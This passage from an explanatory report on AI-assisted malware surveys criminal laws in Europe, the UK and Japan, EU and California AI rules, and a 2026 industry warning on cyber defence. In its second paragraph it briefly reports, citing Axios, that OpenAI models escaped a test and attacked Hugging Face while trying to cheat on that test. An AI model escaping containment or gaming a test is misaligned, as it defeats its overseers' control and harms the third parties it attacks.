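The technology industry has also defended open models. In July, 235 companies signed a letter that Microsoft organised, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). They argued that closed models are not inherently safe, because people can misuse them and outsiders cannot detect some of their failures. One signatory, Nvidia, sells the chips that run both kinds of model, so it benefits when more organisations run their own models.

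The attack on Hugging Face supports the companies' point. Axios reports that it came from OpenAI models that had escaped from a test and were trying to cheat on it. No criminal had downloaded them. Closed models can cause serious harm too, but OpenAI could at least shut its own down.

The "deepseek" filenames in Arctic Wolf's collection suggest that some criminals used DeepSeek's own chatbot, where the company could have monitored them, instead of running its open-weight models themselves.

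### Making malware is already a crime

Article 6 of the 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime requires member countries to criminalise producing, selling or distributing programs designed mainly for offences such as illegal access or damaging data. The person must intend the program to be used for such an offence. The article does not distinguish between code written by a person and code written by AI. It exempts authorised testing, so it does not cover a tester who uses AI to build an attack tool for a consenting client. Countries may, however, opt out of the ban on producing such programs.

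Section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to make, adapt or supply an "article", including a program, intending it to help commit a computer offence. The maximum penalty is two years in prison. Because the offence depends on intention, even a harmless-looking script could qualify. For example, commissioning a script that lists user accounts might be an offence if it is meant for a break-in, but not if an administrator wants it for office use.

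The section also covers people who supply a program believing that it is likely to be used for a computer offence. The UK-based ransomware seller claimed that the products were for education and research, but such a disclaimer would not protect a seller if prosecutors could prove that belief.

Japan has had a specific offence of creating a computer virus since 2011. It applies to people who, without a legitimate reason, create a program that makes other people's computers act against their users' wishes. In October 2024 the Tokyo District Court convicted a 25-year-old man who had used several generative AI services to make malware. It sentenced him to three years in prison, suspended for four years. The Japanese press reported that he had no technical training and had hoped to make money from ransomware, but that police had found no victims.

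The conviction shows that a court can treat the person who requested the code as its creator. It is weaker evidence about skill, because nobody showed that the man's program would have worked in a real attack or earned him anything.

In February 2025, Japanese police announced the arrest of three teenagers suspected of using ChatGPT to improve a program that broke into Rakuten Mobile accounts so they could open phone lines and resell them. In December, police arrested a 17-year-old over an attack on an internet café chain that exposed millions of customer records. He was also suspected of using ChatGPT, but he had reportedly been programming for years, so his case is little evidence of what beginners can do with AI.

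All these laws depend on finding the person responsible, and no publication about the June intrusion has reported an arrest.

### What AI laws require of developers

Criminal offences that depend on intention or belief are hard to apply to a company when a stranger misuses its general-purpose chatbot. Newer AI laws place separate duties on developers, but these mainly cover the most powerful models and the most serious harm.

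Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of models with "systemic risk" to test them, reduce large-scale dangers, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which lists cyberattacks among the risks they should assess. The Act does not require a company to refuse every request for a malicious script.

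Developers of the most powerful open-weight models have these duties too, but they cannot monitor copies that other people run. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (May 2025) found significant gaps in how the Act and the code dealt with such models. It appeared two months before the final code, so some of its criticisms may apply only to earlier drafts.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers only single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. For cyberattacks, the model must also have acted without meaningful human oversight. Using a chatbot to write a reconnaissance script would fall far outside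 that definition.

### The open letter of August 2026

On 27 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other organisations issued a joint warning that defenders had "a limited window" and that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread and sophisticated in the coming months (OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*). Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that defenders had only months to prepare, although the signatories had not set a date.

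Much of their advice concerned old problems, such as unpatched software, weak login protection and accounts with more access than they need. They urged every organisation to fix its most dangerous weaknesses first, and to set higher standards for the software it buys or builds, including code written by AI. They wanted governments to fund defences for essential services and expand verified-access programmes faster. They wrote that AI companies should provide money, training, practical help and access to models, especially for hospitals, water suppliers and others with small budgets.

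Many of the signatories sell AI or security products and would gain from a surge in spending on defence, but their advice on passwords and updates is sound. Axios noted that they promised no specific investments and set no deadlines, so outsiders have few commitments to check. Google's support for security clinics is easier to check. Flynn reports that the company's charitable arm has given $36 million to 35 American clinics, which have provided free help to more than 1,250 hospitals, school districts and local utilities.
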